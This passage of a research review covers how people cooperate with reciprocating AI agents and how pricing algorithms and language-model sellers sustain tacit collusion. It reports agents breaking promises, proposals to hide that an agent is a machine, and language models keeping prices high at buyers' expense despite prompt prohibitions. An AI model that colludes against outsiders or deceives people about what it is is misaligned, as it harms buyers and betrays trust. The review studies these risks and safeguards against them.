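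The students knew that they changed partners every round, so they couldn't build a relationship with an agent, and an agent couldn't punish them later. Direct reciprocity therefore can't explain the result. Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents appealed to "strong reciprocity", people's willingness to cooperate with those who do the same even when they gain nothing from it later. The students' beliefs about other students fit this idea. Those who met fair agents expected the most cooperation from others, while those who met cooperative agents were split on whether others would return the kindness or exploit it. But the researchers acknowledge that their design can't confirm the explanation.

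Agents of all three types often agreed to cooperate. Cooperative agents kept their agreements, fair agents occasionally broke theirs, and selfish agents often did. In the curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to the data from all three types, human cooperation rose with the rate of broken promises and then fell. Based on their published coefficients, cooperation peaked when about 18% of promises were broken.

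The study does not show that an agent should lie now and then, because the persona affected the agents' messages, choices and promise-keeping all at once, and the researchers never varied promise-breaking on its own. The students' behavior may also have led the agents to break promises, rather than the reverse. Fair agents broke agreements mainly to avoid risk or unequal outcomes, and a student who seemed unreliable could have given them a reason to. Occasional promise-breaking might therefore be a side effect of being hard to exploit.

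Some of the penalty also remained, as students broke their promises to fair agents more often than their promises to other people. But they reached more agreements with fair agents, which helped keep overall cooperation rates similar.

### What one conversation changes

Anwar and Georgalos studied conversation in a setting where direct reciprocity was possible. They had 234 people play seven repeated games each, with the payoffs used for the junction (37, 30, 17 and 0) and a continuation probability of 0.8. Three groups knew they were playing with an AI, GPT-5.2, which started each game with no memory of earlier ones. A fourth group played with other people.

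| Partner and opportunity to chat | People | Cooperation in first rounds | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 58% | 49% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 72 | 92% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 89% | 85% |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 83% | 76% |

A single conversation produced almost all of the increase. GPT-5.2 began by cooperating in about 90% or more of games in every group, so its opening moves can't explain the difference. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the human almost always defected first. GPT-5.2 then usually retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average. As with S++, an agent that showed reciprocity only through its moves got much less cooperation than it offered.

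People who could chat showed no machine penalty. They cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a person, a difference of borderline significance that shrank to 3 points in the last three games. But the experiment doesn't show that chat removed a penalty, because it had no pairs of people who played without chat. GPT-5.2 was also a steadier partner than most people, which could have hidden some reluctance to cooperate with a machine.

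Other differences between the groups make the comparison less reliable. People had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round but only 40 with another person. Both groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the other two played in Birmingham. Neither difference is likely to explain a 35-point effect of conversation, but together they could account for 8 points.

The conversations with the AI contained more planning than those between people. In the chats before a game, GPT-5.2 stated an identifiable rule in 98% of cases, most often tit-for-tat, while its human partners did so in 21%. People chatting with each other typically wrote a couple of words and never mentioned punishment.

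Anwar and Georgalos report that speakers almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats after a defection. The AI, GPT-5.2, wrote nearly all of these messages, although the paper describes the pattern as one in people's behaviour. By the paper's figures, GPT-5.2 made at least 94 of the 108 threats that could be checked. Some of these may have been warnings about the next defection, in which case cooperating once more would not have broken them.

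The partner's identity also seemed to change people's strategies. The researchers estimated how many people followed each of six fixed rules, allowing for mistakes. The estimates below are for people who chatted before every round.

| Rule | With an AI | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 40% |
| Other conditional rules | 54% | 28% + 12% = 40% |
| Always defect | 6% | 5% |

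This is weak evidence that people tended to reciprocate with other people and to cooperate unconditionally with the AI. All of these rules except always defecting prescribe cooperation until somebody defects, so they can be distinguished only in the rounds after a defection, which made up 16% of rounds with the AI and 29% with people. The difference in tit-for-tat was statistically significant, but the difference in unconditional cooperation was just short of significance. Even with the AI, more than half of the participants best fitted a conditional rule. When people chatted only before the game, 56% best fitted permanent retaliation and 14% unconditional cooperation.

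### Reconciling the results

The studies' main results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies differed in whether people met the same partner again, whether they could talk with that partner, and how the partner behaved.

| Study | Same partner again? | Conversation? | Partner's behaviour | Machine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | No | No | Cooperated as often as people | Yes, where exploitation paid |
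| Karpus and colleagues, Japan | No | No | Cooperated as often as people | Not detected |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Yes | No | S++ or a person | About 10 points |
| Makovi and colleagues | Yes | No | People, described as machines | Yes, unless others could both reward and punish |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | Cooperative, selfish or fair | Only with cooperative and selfish agents |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Yes | Yes | Opened with cooperation, then retaliated | Not detected |

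Repetition alone didn't remove the penalty for being a machine, which lasted through 50 rounds with S++. Conversation alone wasn't enough either, since Wang and colleagues' cooperative and selfish agents could talk just as the fair ones could. Disclosing that a partner was a machine reduced cooperation when the machine was silent. With agents that talked, Wang and colleagues got the same main results when they told students only that a partner might be a person or a machine, which suggests that the agents' conduct mattered more than the label.

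The best-fitting explanation is that people withhold cooperation when a machine looks safe to exploit, and cooperate when they have agreed on a plan with an agent that doesn't tolerate exploitation. This is still a hypothesis, because no experiment varied repetition, conversation, disclosure and conduct together, and the studies used different games, populations and machines.

The studies also measured different effects. Ishowo-Oloko et al. and Makovi et al. could compare how people treated partners that behaved alike but had different labels. The two studies with language models compared machines with people, so they measured the combined effect of the label and the machine's behaviour. An agent that matches human partners in such a test may have overcome the penalty by behaving better than people do, without changing how people feel about machines.

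### Design choices

An agent should open with cooperation, as people expect it to, but it shouldn't promise to cooperate whatever happens. Karpus and colleagues warn that publicising machines as benevolent by default could make people more willing to exploit them. When favours can vary in size, the agent can start with a small one and offer more once the person returns it. This also avoids setting generosity by nationality, which would penalise individuals for how others in their country had behaved.

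The agent should explain its rule before the first interaction. A single chat worked about as well as one before every round, so repeating it seems unnecessary, at least with a reliable agent. A self-driving car can't negotiate with a commuter at a junction, but its manufacturer could tell local drivers that the car takes turns and will stop giving way to drivers who don't. Nobody has tested whether a notice like this works as well as a conversation in which the person agrees to the plan.

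Promises should state their conditions. If the car says "I'll wait tomorrow if you wait today" and the other person doesn't wait, it can stop waiting without breaking its promise. GPT-5.2 achieved high cooperation with conditional promises that it nearly always kept, so an agent doesn't need to copy the occasional betrayals of Wang and colleagues' fair agents. For the same reason, it shouldn't threaten a response it doesn't intend to carry out.

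An agent that learns from people also needs protection against becoming as reluctant to cooperate as they are. One option is to keep offering cooperation at fixed intervals, however badly earlier rounds have gone. At the junction, if the car waits and the commuter pushes in, the car scores 17 points less than if it had pushed in too. If the car makes this offer once every 20 rounds, it loses an average of 0.85 points a round. A commuter who never cooperates gains only 1 point a round from these offers, far less than the 13 points they would gain by moving to mutual cooperation.

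The designer must also protect people who trust the machine too much. If many people cooperate unconditionally with an agent they can talk to, training the agent only for its own reward encourages it to exploit them. For example, a self-driving car that learns that a commuter always waits should still take its turn to wait.

### Why an agent should disclose what it is

The case for hiding a machine's identity is that disclosing it lowered cooperation with S++ by 10 points. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare concealment to orchestra auditions behind a screen, which reduce discrimination and help orchestras hire better musicians. They suggest that people might agree to a similar policy for machines if they value the extra cooperation enough. People would have to accept the policy in advance, because a machine couldn't ask for consent each time without revealing that it was a machine.

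The comparison between hiding a machine's identity and screening musicians at an audition is weak. Everyone at an audition knows about the screen, and it protects musicians from unfair treatment. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues themselves say that discrimination against machines is not a serious problem and that concealment may conflict with respect and dignity. In a social dilemma, the machine's owner also profits from the other person's false belief that the machine is human. That person may have good reasons to treat a machine differently. For example, it can deal with thousands of people at once or pass on what it learns about them.

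Concealment could also damage cooperation between people. Karpus and colleagues point out that if people can't tell whether a partner is human, they may start treating other humans as they treat machines. An agent that lies about what it is also gives people a reason to doubt its promises, which are useful only if people believe them.

Disclosing that an agent is a machine may not reduce cooperation much if the agent is fair and can talk. In both studies with language models, some disclosed agents got about as much cooperation as people did. Designers should try fairness and communication before disguises, including the milder kind that de Melo and Terada tested. A regretful face suggests a feeling that the program may not have, while a short message saying that the agent will cooperate again conveys the same intention honestly. If an openly identified agent still gets less cooperation than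 a disguised one, its owner should accept the loss, because the person dealing with it never agreed to be deceived.

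## Placing reciprocating agents in groups and networks

A reciprocating agent protects itself from a selfish partner by withholding help, but in a group it often can't withhold help from one member alone. In the four-player game that Makovi and colleagues used, each member receives 0.4 tokens for every token a player contributes. If an agent stops contributing because one member never does, the free rider and the two members who do contribute each lose 0.4 tokens for every token withheld, so two-thirds of the punishment falls on the contributors. In a group of ten with one free rider, eight-ninths of it would. If the contributors also reciprocate, they may stop contributing in response, and one free rider could end cooperation for the whole group.

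In a large population, a self-driving car may meet thousands of drivers only once each. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, so a driver who never gives way gains from every new car that uses it, and no car gets a second round to respond.

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, tested tit-for-tat bots (simple programs that play as members) in groups of people. They recruited 1,024 people for 64 groups of 16 and linked each person to some of the others in the group. In each of 30 rounds, a player could either pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or give nothing to any of them. In groups without bots, cooperation fell from 65% to 36%. Linking each person to a tit-for-tat bot did not materially change cooperation.

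The payoffs suggest why. People began with 5.4 neighbours on average, including the bot, so cooperating cost them about 27 cents a round, while the bot could respond to defection only by withholding 10 cents. To have more effect, a response has to involve other people or penalise the defector more heavily, and designers have tried to do this through reputation, choice of partner and targeted sanctions.

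### Reputation and the rules that assign it

Indirect reciprocity relies on reputation, so it needs an assessment rule. The rule gives a donor a new standing based on what the donor did and whether the recipient was in good or bad standing. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, set out four common rules. The table shows the donor's new standing under each.

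| Rule | Helps someone good | Refuses someone good | Helps someone bad | Refuses someone bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The rules differ only in how they judge behaviour toward people in bad standing. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other person 2. Ben never helps anyone and is in bad standing. Carla, who helps only people in good standing, sees Ana refuse Ben's request for help.

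Under image scoring, the refusal puts Ana in bad standing. Carla then refuses to help Ana, who has saved 1 point and lost 2. Carla's refusal damages her own standing too, so others refuse her in turn. Ana would have done better to help Ben, but if everyone reasons this way, Ben gets help from everybody and gives none. Under simple standing or stern judging, Ana stays in good standing, saves 1 point and still receives 2 from Carla. Under shunning, Ana loses her good standing whether or not she helps Ben, just because he asked.

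Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled what happens when artificial agents join such a system. All 100 players are simulated. Those representing people either always help, always refuse, or discriminate by helping only those in good standing, and they tend to copy the strategy of whoever earns more. The artificial agents never change their strategy.

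With the payoffs from the example, the simulated people mostly refused to help under all four rules. Adding four discriminating agents raised cooperation considerably under every rule except shunning. When the recipient gained only 1.1 times what the helper gave up, about 15 agents in 100 were enough for almost everyone to cooperate under simple standing and stern judging.

The agents worked partly by example and partly by changing what each strategy earned. When Pires and Santos prevented the simulated people from copying the agents, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern. Agents that always helped left the people's own cooperation largely unchanged, because defectors exploited the agents. When a small share of agents always refused to help, cooperation collapsed even if helping was very valuable.

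The effect also depended on the agents' own reputations. When everyone always regarded them as good, cooperation rose even under shunning. When everyone always regarded them as bad, a few agents still raised cooperation, but a large number lowered it, partly because they refused to help each other. A designer therefore needs to know whether people will judge machines by their conduct or assume from the start that they are bad.

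This model also assumes that everybody agrees on everyone's standing. If Carla hasn't heard about Ben, Ana's justified refusal looks like selfishness to her. Researchers call this the punishment dilemma. Pires and Santos (2025) modelled it in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* by giving each simulated person a private opinion of every other. Cooperation almost disappeared under every rule except image scoring, which ignores the recipient's standing.

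They then had people interact part of the time with a single discriminating agent, such as a chatbot that many people use. The agent's treatment of people made the standings of cooperators and defectors easier to tell apart. A small share of interactions with the agent was enough to raise cooperation under image scoring and simple standing. Under stern judging and shunning, cooperation rose only with a larger share, but it then became almost universal.

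In this outcome, many of the simulated people helped everyone and left it to the agent to refuse defectors. That gives the agent's owner a lot of power. It also makes mistakes more serious, since one wrong entry in a shared record would affect a person wherever the record is used.

*Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (Neto, Pires and colleagues, 2025) studied whether children aged 8 to 10 judge a robot by its reputation. Each child watched a robot either cooperate or refuse to cooperate with another child in a game, then played the same game with the robot. Among the 116 children in the analysis, 81% of those who saw the robot cooperate then cooperated with it, compared with 36% of those who saw it refuse.

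The game was close to a Stag Hunt, so a child who expected the robot to cooperate did best by cooperating too. The children may therefore have been predicting the robot's next move rather than rewarding or punishing it. A game in which helping always lowers the helper's own payoff would test indirect reciprocity more directly.

Neto and colleagues then simulated learning robots that met children who behaved like those in the experiment. A robot could keep three bricks or risk them for a total of five, so cooperating was worthwhile if at least 60% of children cooperated in return. Two of three simple learning algorithms learned to cooperate with these payoffs. The third learned to cooperate only when the reward was larger, even though cooperating already earned more bricks on average.

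### Learning to manage a reputation

Learning is harder when more people are involved, because the reward for helping arrives late and comes from someone other than the person helped. Helping Ana today affects how Ana rates the agent, which affects how Carla treats it next week. An ordinary learner observes only that helping reduced its immediate reward and that somebody was generous later.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* describes a learner that estimates each link in this chain. In its game, a donor chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1, and the recipient publishes a rating of the donor, also from 0 to 1. Later donors see the rating. Along the shortest route, the effect of a gift on the agent's later income is

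change in rating per unit given × change in reputation per unit of rating × change in later gifts per unit of reputation × value of a gift.

Suppose the agent's reputation is the average of its last five ratings, and it receives one gift after each rating. Giving a full unit to someone in good standing raises the agent's rating by 0.9, and therefore its reputation by 0.18. If donors give 0.8 units more for each increase of 1 in reputation, each of the next five gifts grows by 0.144 units. If the donor loses 1 point for each unit given and the recipient gains 3, the agent gives up 1 point and gains 5 × 0.144 × 3 = 2.16 points.

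Under stern judging, giving to someone in bad standing lowers the agent's rating instead of raising it. If the rating falls by 0.9, the agent loses 1 point by giving and another 2.16 through the lower rating. The agent therefore has an incentive to help people in good standing and refuse those in bad standing.

The full method also includes longer routes, such as how the agent's ratings of others affect what those others do later. Standard software for training neural networks adds up all the routes in one pass. The agent uses its past interactions to model how each of the others gives and rates, so it doesn't need access to their programs. It improves its own policy against those models, then collects new data and repeats the process.

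In the main simulation, the learner chose both gifts and ratings in a group of three. One of the other two agents always defected, and the other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner earned 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. Four other learning methods, including one that adjusts rewards by reputation, did not adapt to the partner's standing in the tests that required it. The new method has a significant weakness among strangers, where reputation matters most. When each donor met each recipient only once, its score fell to 79%, and its ratings no longer depended on what the donor had done.

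The other agents in these simulations followed fixed rules, and the method teaches the learner the best response to those rules, whether or not that response is reciprocal. In a Prisoner's Dilemma version, the learner exploited partners in good standing. Its ratings may also be dishonest, because it chooses them for their effect on its own income. A designer could let the agent learn what to give but make its ratings follow a fixed assessment rule.

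### Changing who meets whom

People can also respond to a defector by leaving. In the experiment by Shirado and Christakis, the game randomly selected 5% of pairs in each round and let one person in each pair make or break a link. In some groups, each bot always cooperated and also gave its human neighbour an extra chance to make or break a link.

| Extra opportunity from the bots | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
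|---|---|---|
| None (no bots) | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Make or cut a link with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Make a link with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cut a link with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Extra chances to change partners, offered at random, were enough to stop the decline. Directing those chances at defectors produced the increase. Introducing people to cooperators backfired, probably because it linked defectors to cooperators, who then became less willing to cooperate.

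The successful bots followed a fixed program that changed the network, and people decided whether to cut each link. The experiment therefore supports giving people a way to avoid defectors. Because the bots did not reciprocate or learn, it provides little evidence about how well a reciprocating agent would do in their place. Each version had only eight groups, but the bots also worked when people knew they were bots. In a further experiment, a single bot with five links and a mixed strategy was enough to support cooperation.

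Bots that only cooperate have had less consistent effects. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that a few hidden cooperative bots can increase cooperation, especially if they are spread across the network, but that groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of people alone.

A commuter can't choose which cars to meet at a junction, so this remedy suits online markets and work teams better than roads. It also needs to include a way to regain links, because someone who has lost every link has no opportunity to show that they have changed.

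### Sanctions against one person

When nobody can leave, an agent can still refuse one person's offer or penalize only that person. In the machine-penalty experiments, being able to both reward and punish individuals closed the gap in contributions.

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) compared refusal with generosity in a simulation of the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of 1, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The simulation had 100 simulated people in each role. Proposers offered either half or a tenth, and people in both roles copied successful players.

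Agents that refused anything below half led people in both roles to adopt fair behaviour. One such agent was enough when people were only slightly inclined to copy success, but about 58 were needed when they almost always did so. Agents that always offered half had much less effect and became useless when people strongly copied success. When an agent refuses an offer of a tenth, it loses 0.1 and the unfair proposer loses 0.9, but a generous offer benefits receivers whether or not they insist on fairness.

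A third kind of agent did best. It offered half to receivers who would refuse anything less and a tenth to everyone else, so receivers who insisted on fairness got more. Song and colleagues assumed that this agent knew in advance what each person would accept. Even if a real agent could predict this, the policy would give the worst deals to the people least able to refuse them.

### Agents that copy people

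In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) modelled agents that increase the effect of each person's choice. A person and k neighbours each contribute 1 coin or nothing. The game multiplies the total by r and divides it equally among all k + 1 players. A contributor gets back r/(k + 1) of their own coin, so in a group of five they recover the whole coin only if r is at least 5.

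Suppose agents make up a share ρ of the neighbours and copy the person's choice. Someone who contributes then adds 1 + ρk coins to the total instead of 1. Contributing pays if r(1 + ρk)/(k + 1) ≥ 1, and therefore

r ≥ (k + 1)/(1 + ρk).

In a group of five, this lowers the threshold from 5 to 2.5 if a quarter of the neighbours are agents, and to about 1.7 if half are. The simulations matched the formula.

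Two other policies left the threshold unchanged. Agents that always contributed added the same amount whatever the person did, so they gave nobody a reason to contribute. When simulated people could set the agents' behaviour, they made the agents contribute and kept their own coins.

The study had no human participants, but Kish (2026) says in *Can AI make society less selfish?*, a Michigan State University article announcing the journal version, that the agents "override natural human greed". Yasseri and colleagues describe copying as a mechanism that researchers still need to test in groups of people and machines.

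The agents in the model copy one central player at a time, which also avoids the main difficulty of groups. If two people in the same group choose differently, an agent has to decide whom to copy, and its choice will either hurt the contributor or reward the free rider.

Adding more agents doesn't always increase cooperation. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, derived that cooperation in their network model is highest with an intermediate share of agents. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that in some models a small share of agents that always cooperate can stabilise cooperation, although this depends on how strongly people tend to copy those who do well. They also warn that most models treat agents as independent, whereas one company may own many agents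 that act together.

There is little evidence from people about such mixtures. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that groups succeeded more often when participants let an agent play for them, but the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents.

### One rule or several

Tsvetkova and colleagues advise designers to build and train machines separately for dealing with people and for dealing with other machines, and to consider how people deal with each other. They cite bargaining algorithms that learned from human-only markets and adapted poorly to negotiations between people and machines. They also cite driverless cars that learned from human driving and caused traffic jams when they met each other.

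A single general rule also has advantages. It is easier to explain, works when the agent can't tell whether its partner is a person or a machine, and protects against favouritism. Hintze and Adami imagine a manufacturer that programs its cars to be especially courteous to cars of the same brand. In simulations, Smit and Santos found that assessment rules can produce cooperation that benefits one group more than the other when they judge behaviour within groups differently from behaviour between groups.

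Designers can resolve much of this conflict by using the same standard of conduct for everyone but varying how the agent applies it. A self-driving car could return courtesy and stop doing favours for known defectors, whether they are people or machines. With another self-driving car, it could exchange signed records of past turns and respond at once. With a commuter, it should allow for more mistakes, wait longer before withholding a favour, and explain why it did so. People tend to judge machines more by their actions than by their reasons, so a justified refusal may look selfish without an explanation. These two cases differ enough to require separate training and testing.

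Manufacturers can follow one standard and still use different programs. Tsvetkova and colleagues recommend diversity because similar machines can fail together. When a major anti-vandalism bot on Wikipedia stopped working, other bots and human editors eventually caught up with the repairs.

The designer also has to check whether the agent changes how people treat each other, which tests with only the agent's own partners would miss.

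## Preventing cooperation between machines that harms others

All the rules described so far depend only on how the players treat each other, so they work equally well when the cooperation harms somebody else. Two self-driving cars from the same manufacturer could take turns with each other and keep a human driver waiting. Pricing is a clearer example, and researchers have studied it far more.

Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each has an agent that sets a high or low price every day. The junction payoffs can serve as daily profits. Each shop earns 30 if both prices are high and 17 if both are low. A shop that undercuts the other earns 37, and the other earns nothing. Keeping the price high counts as cooperating, and undercutting counts as defecting. Tit-for-tat still deters defection if d is at least 0.35, and d is well above that for shops that compete every day.

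Those payoffs don't include the buyers' loss. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a standard model of a market with four sellers. If all four raise their prices from the competitive level to the monopoly level, which maximises their joint profit, the model's demand formula implies that buyers lose about 1.38 for every 1 the sellers gain. Part of the loss is money that goes to the sellers, and the rest is the value of purchases that buyers give up. At that rate, buyers would lose about 36 when the two shops jointly gain 60 − 34 = 26. The loss of 10 in the middle row is an assumption.

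| Prices | Shops' joint profit | Buyers' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| One high, one low | 37 | 10 | 27 |
| Both high | 60 | 36 | 24 |

High prices reduce total welfare if buyers lose more than the 26 that the two selling agents gain. If people buy the same amount at either price, they lose exactly 26, so total welfare stays the same but buyers are still worse off. Giving the two agents a shared reward would not help, because it would lead them to choose the high price.

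### Simulated sellers

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement. High prices alone don't prove it, because the sellers must also have a reason not to undercut each other, usually that the others would punish them for it.

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two Q-learners repeatedly chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. Training continued until neither learner's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, the learners reached 70% to 90%, depending on the training settings. In the main setting, two learners reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%.

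The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its price in response, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut first made less profit than it would have by leaving its price alone. This tested punishment directly, but only for price cuts that last one round.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and got similarly high prices. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then calculated the best plan against each trained seller, considering plans that keep deviating as well. The best plan raised profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original study, it raised profit by 10.4%. Prices stayed high because neither seller had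 discovered the better plan.

They also found that sellers responded to a rival's price increase much as they did to a price cut, and that 89% of pairs returned to the same prices from any starting point. These two results are weaker evidence against punishment, because win-stay-lose-shift also responds to any departure from mutual cooperation and always returns to it, yet can make defection unprofitable.

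Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, found that strategy in a simpler market. Sixty computerised buyers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller and would pay up to 4. The competitive price was 1, and the continuation probability was 0.95. The best-performing algorithm charged 4 as long as everyone did, dropped to 1 after any deviation, and returned to 4 once everyone had charged 1. A seller that cuts its price to 3 against this algorithm earns 180 in that round and 30 in the punishment round, for a total of 210. Keeping the price at 4 earns 240 over the same two rounds. The learned strategies made deviating unprofitable in 81.4% of Werner's simulations with two sellers and 62.7% of those with three. With six possible prices instead of 15, the algorithms had far fewer situations to learn about, which may explain why they punished more effectively.

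Werner also had people set prices in the same market, some of them against the best-performing algorithm. The table shows average market prices.

| Sellers | Two-seller market | Three-seller market |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One algorithm, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two algorithms, one person | – | 2.48 |
| Algorithms only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

When both sellers were algorithms, buyers paid nearly the maximum they were willing to pay. People improved with practice, but by their third game, prices set by pairs of people had reached only 2.84. Prices set by groups of three people reached 2.40, about the same as with three algorithms. A single algorithm didn't raise prices significantly in either market. The results for two sellers differ from those of Kasberger and colleagues, whose Q-learners generally cooperated less than people did.

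### Real markets

Researchers who study real markets usually can't see the software or force a seller to cut its price, so they have to infer punishment from the prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They identified likely adopters by sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. To separate the software's effect from a station's reasons for adopting it, they used the rate of adoption across the station's brand.

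*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that margins rose by about 15% on average after gas stations adopted pricing software. Stations without local competitors saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. Better forecasting alone can't easily explain this pattern. After adoption, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Fast matching can punish undercutting by making it pointless, but ordinary competitors match price cuts too.

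Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. During the recession that began in 2008, buildings that used pricing software lowered their rents and filled more apartments than similar buildings without it. During the recovery, they charged more and left more apartments empty. Calder-Wang and Kim then estimated tenants' demand and tested which model best explained the rents. The best-fitting model was one in which users of the same software maximise their joint profit, at an estimated cost to tenants of about $25 a month per apartment. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different software.

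That study didn't test for punishment. Shared software doesn't need punishment, since a single program can recommend high rents to every landlord. Pooled data could also affect rents without collusion, a possibility that Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) set out to examine in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

Pricing software doesn't always raise prices, either. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports on a study of nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon. Prices fell in categories where algorithmic pricing was widespread and shoppers considered fewer options.

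### Language models as sellers

Lee had language models run all four sellers in the market model described above, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with little or no reasoning. Each was told to maximise long-run profit, and none could communicate with the others. Lee ran 20 games of 200 rounds for each of 11 line-ups: four with a single model, six with two models running two sellers each, and one with all four models. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

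The evidence for punishment is weak here. In mixed markets, Gemini kept its price high while its rivals charged a few cents less and earned more. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. That looks more like one seller leading and the others following than like tit-for-tat. Lee recounts an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 agents often wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid price wars. These notes suggest a fear of retaliation, but a model's stated reasons may not be the cause of its choice.

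### How easily the high prices break down

Critics have good reasons to doubt that the early simulations describe real markets, including the long training time. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' learners needed about 850,000 rounds, or eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Training the agents in advance wouldn't help much with a new rival. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained sellers with rivals they hadn't trained with and switched off learning, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Language models largely remove the objection about training time, since they can reach high prices within a few dozen rounds.

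The results also depend on the algorithm. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learners in a market where the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer. They ran each of the 28 possible pairings for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has tried too rarely to judge, 20 ended near the competitive price. Two UCB sellers kept prices near the maximum, even though each learned only from its own profit and so couldn't deliberately punish the other. Language models also kept prices high in this market if they saw a full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round.

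Identical sellers may collude more easily than different ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that differences in patience undermine high prices, because the less patient seller has more reason to undercut. But Lee found that markets with a mix of models were, as a group, no more competitive than uniform ones, although the market with one seller of each kind was more competitive. Designers therefore can't count on variety alone to protect buyers.

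Learning sellers may also be uncommon. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) says that software with fixed rules remains far more common in online retail. The simulations are therefore a limited guide to today's prices, but a fixed rule such as "match the cheapest rival" can discourage undercutting too.

### Safeguards for outsiders

A designer can include outsiders' losses in an agent's objective. Suppose each shop's agent maximises its own profit minus w times the buyers' loss. At w = 0.2, high prices are worth 30 − 0.2 × 36 = 22.8 to each agent, undercutting is worth 37 − 0.2 × 10 = 35, and low prices are still worth 17. The continuation probability needed to sustain high prices rises from 0.35 to 12.2/18, or about 0.68. Above w = 13/36, or about 0.36, low prices are worth more than high prices to both agents, so they have no reason to cooperate in keeping prices high.

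In a market with two sellers, one such agent is enough, because the best reply to a rival that always charges the low price is to do the same. However, the agent's owner earns 17 a day instead of 30, so few owners would choose it. The agent also has to estimate losses it can't observe. A simpler rule is to reciprocate only when the gain doesn't come from outsiders. Taking turns at a junction saves both drivers time, whereas keeping prices high takes money from buyers.

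Another option is to limit what the agent can respond to. Calvano and colleagues' sellers made only modest extra profits when they couldn't remember past prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, language models moved towards competitive prices when they saw summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices every 25 rounds. Several features changed at once, so the summaries may not fully explain the change. But the UCB result shows that sellers can keep prices high even without responding to each other's prices.

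Restricting information can also backfire. *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals*, from the University of Liverpool, describes an Australian competition case in which one of five main petrol retailers lost access to detailed data on rivals' prices. Prices rose, and petrol retailers' annual profits increased by an eight-figure sum. An agent that can't remember past behaviour also can't reciprocate where that would help everyone, so limits on memory should apply only to dealings such as pricing between competitors.

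Telling a language model not to collude is much easier than outside enforcement, but it seems to do little. According to Lee's summary of the experiments in *Institutional AI* (2026), outside enforcement reduced collusion between language-model sellers, whereas a prohibition in the prompt didn't.

Competitors can also keep their agents apart by using different suppliers, sharing no private data and never training their agents together. The American rental study supports this approach, as it found signs of coordination only among users of the same software. However, each supplier then has less data for forecasting demand. The effect of separation may also be temporary. When Calvano and colleagues paired their trained sellers with new partners and let them keep learning, profits fell from 85% to about 20% on their scale, but the sellers regained much of the loss in less than a tenth of the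 original training time.

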